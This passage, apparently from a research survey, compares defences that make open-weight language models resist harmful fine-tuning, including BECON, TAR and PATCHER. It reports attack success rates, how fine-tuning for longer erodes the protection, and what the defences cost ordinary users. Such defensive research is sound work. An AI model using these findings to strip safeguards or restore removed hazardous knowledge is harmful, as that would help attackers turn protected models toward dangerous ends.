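so the model learns to refuse both before and after the simulated attack. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests after fine-tuning from 56.0% to 18.2%. When the harmful data came from a less familiar source, the reduction was only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Protection also weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew.

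*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces BECON, a method that shrinks the gradient g of the harmful loss and makes the curvature of that loss more uneven. A short step of length ρ lowers the harmful loss by about ρ‖g‖, so a small gradient slows harmful fine-tuning. In effect, BECON is meant to make the whole model learn as little from harmful data as a dormant unit learns from any data.

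Most of the benefit came from the smaller gradient. In a test where 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, changing only the curvature reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 20.1%, shrinking only the gradient reduced them to 10.4%, and doing both reduced them to 3.7%.

### How well these defences last

Most of the benefit disappears when an attacker trains for longer. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on purely harmful data. With BECON, 1% of answers were harmful after five passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 53% after 100. TAR and another defence, RepNoise, ended at 55% and 56%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

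TAR has done worse in other researchers' tests than in its original evaluation, which included attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues tried to restore the removed biological knowledge in a TAR-protected model. In four of their five settings, accuracy rose from 29% to more than 60% in an average of 66 to 126 steps. In the PATCHER experiments, a model trained with TAR gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning than one with ordinary safety training. Those experiments used a smaller model than TAR's developers did, and the result may partly be due to TAR not transferring well to it.

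*TamperBench* is the broadest comparison, covering 21 models, five of them with built-in defences. It counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a general test. The worst attack on each model raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general test score from 45% to about 18%. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

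The benchmark's developers also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood full-strength fine-tuning. Against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, one carefully tuned defence cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B. This fits Rosati and colleagues' distinction between accidents and determined attackers. The benchmark did not include AntiDote, PATCHER or BECON, so the evidence for them comes mainly from their own developers.

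Safeguards also need to withstand tampering other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning still break easily under tampering that takes fewer resources and involves no training.

### What legitimate users pay

Most people who fine-tune a public model want to make it better at something harmless. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists four conditions for a good defence, and two of them protect these users. "Stability" means the model stays about as good at harmless tasks as before. "Trainability" means it can learn new harmless tasks in about the same number of steps. The paper treats trainability as optional, but warns that without it ordinary users would have a reason to undo the defence.

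Nguyen and colleagues measured both for BECON:

| Test | Unprotected model (%) | With BECON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, no fine-tuning | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| Truthfulness, no fine-tuning | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| School science, no fine-tuning | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| Everyday reasoning, no fine-tuning | 59.0 | 55.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, after fine-tuning | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Topics of news stories, after fine-tuning | 84.1 | 88.5 |
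| School mathematics, after fine-tuning | 18.2 | 16.0 |

The protected model learned two simple sorting tasks about as well as the original model, or better, but did worse at mathematics, which depends on longer chains of reasoning. It's hard to say from only three tasks whether this difference is a pattern.

The other new methods have smaller reported drawbacks. Sanyal and colleagues found an average accuracy of 66.4% after fine-tuning on four benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for a model with ordinary safety training, while harmful answers fell from 15.2% to 6.3%. PATCHER preserved accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning, but the developer's safety training takes 2.25 times as long, or 1.55 times as long with more hardware. Neither result shows how many extra steps a user would need to reach the same accuracy, which the trainability condition requires.

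SpecDef slows learning on all data, including the data legitimate users train on. Any attempt to limit a model's trainable units would do the same. An attacker may need to go through this slower training only once, since others can copy the corrupted model, while legitimate users go through it each time they fine-tune for a new purpose.

A selective defence avoids this problem only if harmful and harmless training change the weights in different ways. Suppose a defence blocks all movement along the harmful gradient, and the gradient of a harmless task has cosine similarity c with it. On a small first step, the harmless task keeps 1 − c² of its normal progress, which is 99% when c is 0.1 but only 36% when c is 0.8. The defence therefore slows training most for users working on subjects close to the forbidden one.

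Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a similar drawback when they suppressed a whole subject during pre-training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

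With suppression, loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than in the unfiltered model, but loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher, compared with 0.44 after filtering alone. In the smallest model, suppression roughly doubled the increase in biology loss, from 0.49 to 1.01, so larger models may be better at separating neighbouring subjects.

Even the twentyfold increase is a small obstacle. The model's pre-training used about 20 billion tokens, and an attacker would need only about 0.01% as much text to catch up on this measure. A hospital adapting the same model for its doctors would also face the full twentyfold increase, because its training data would look just like the data the defence was meant to resist.
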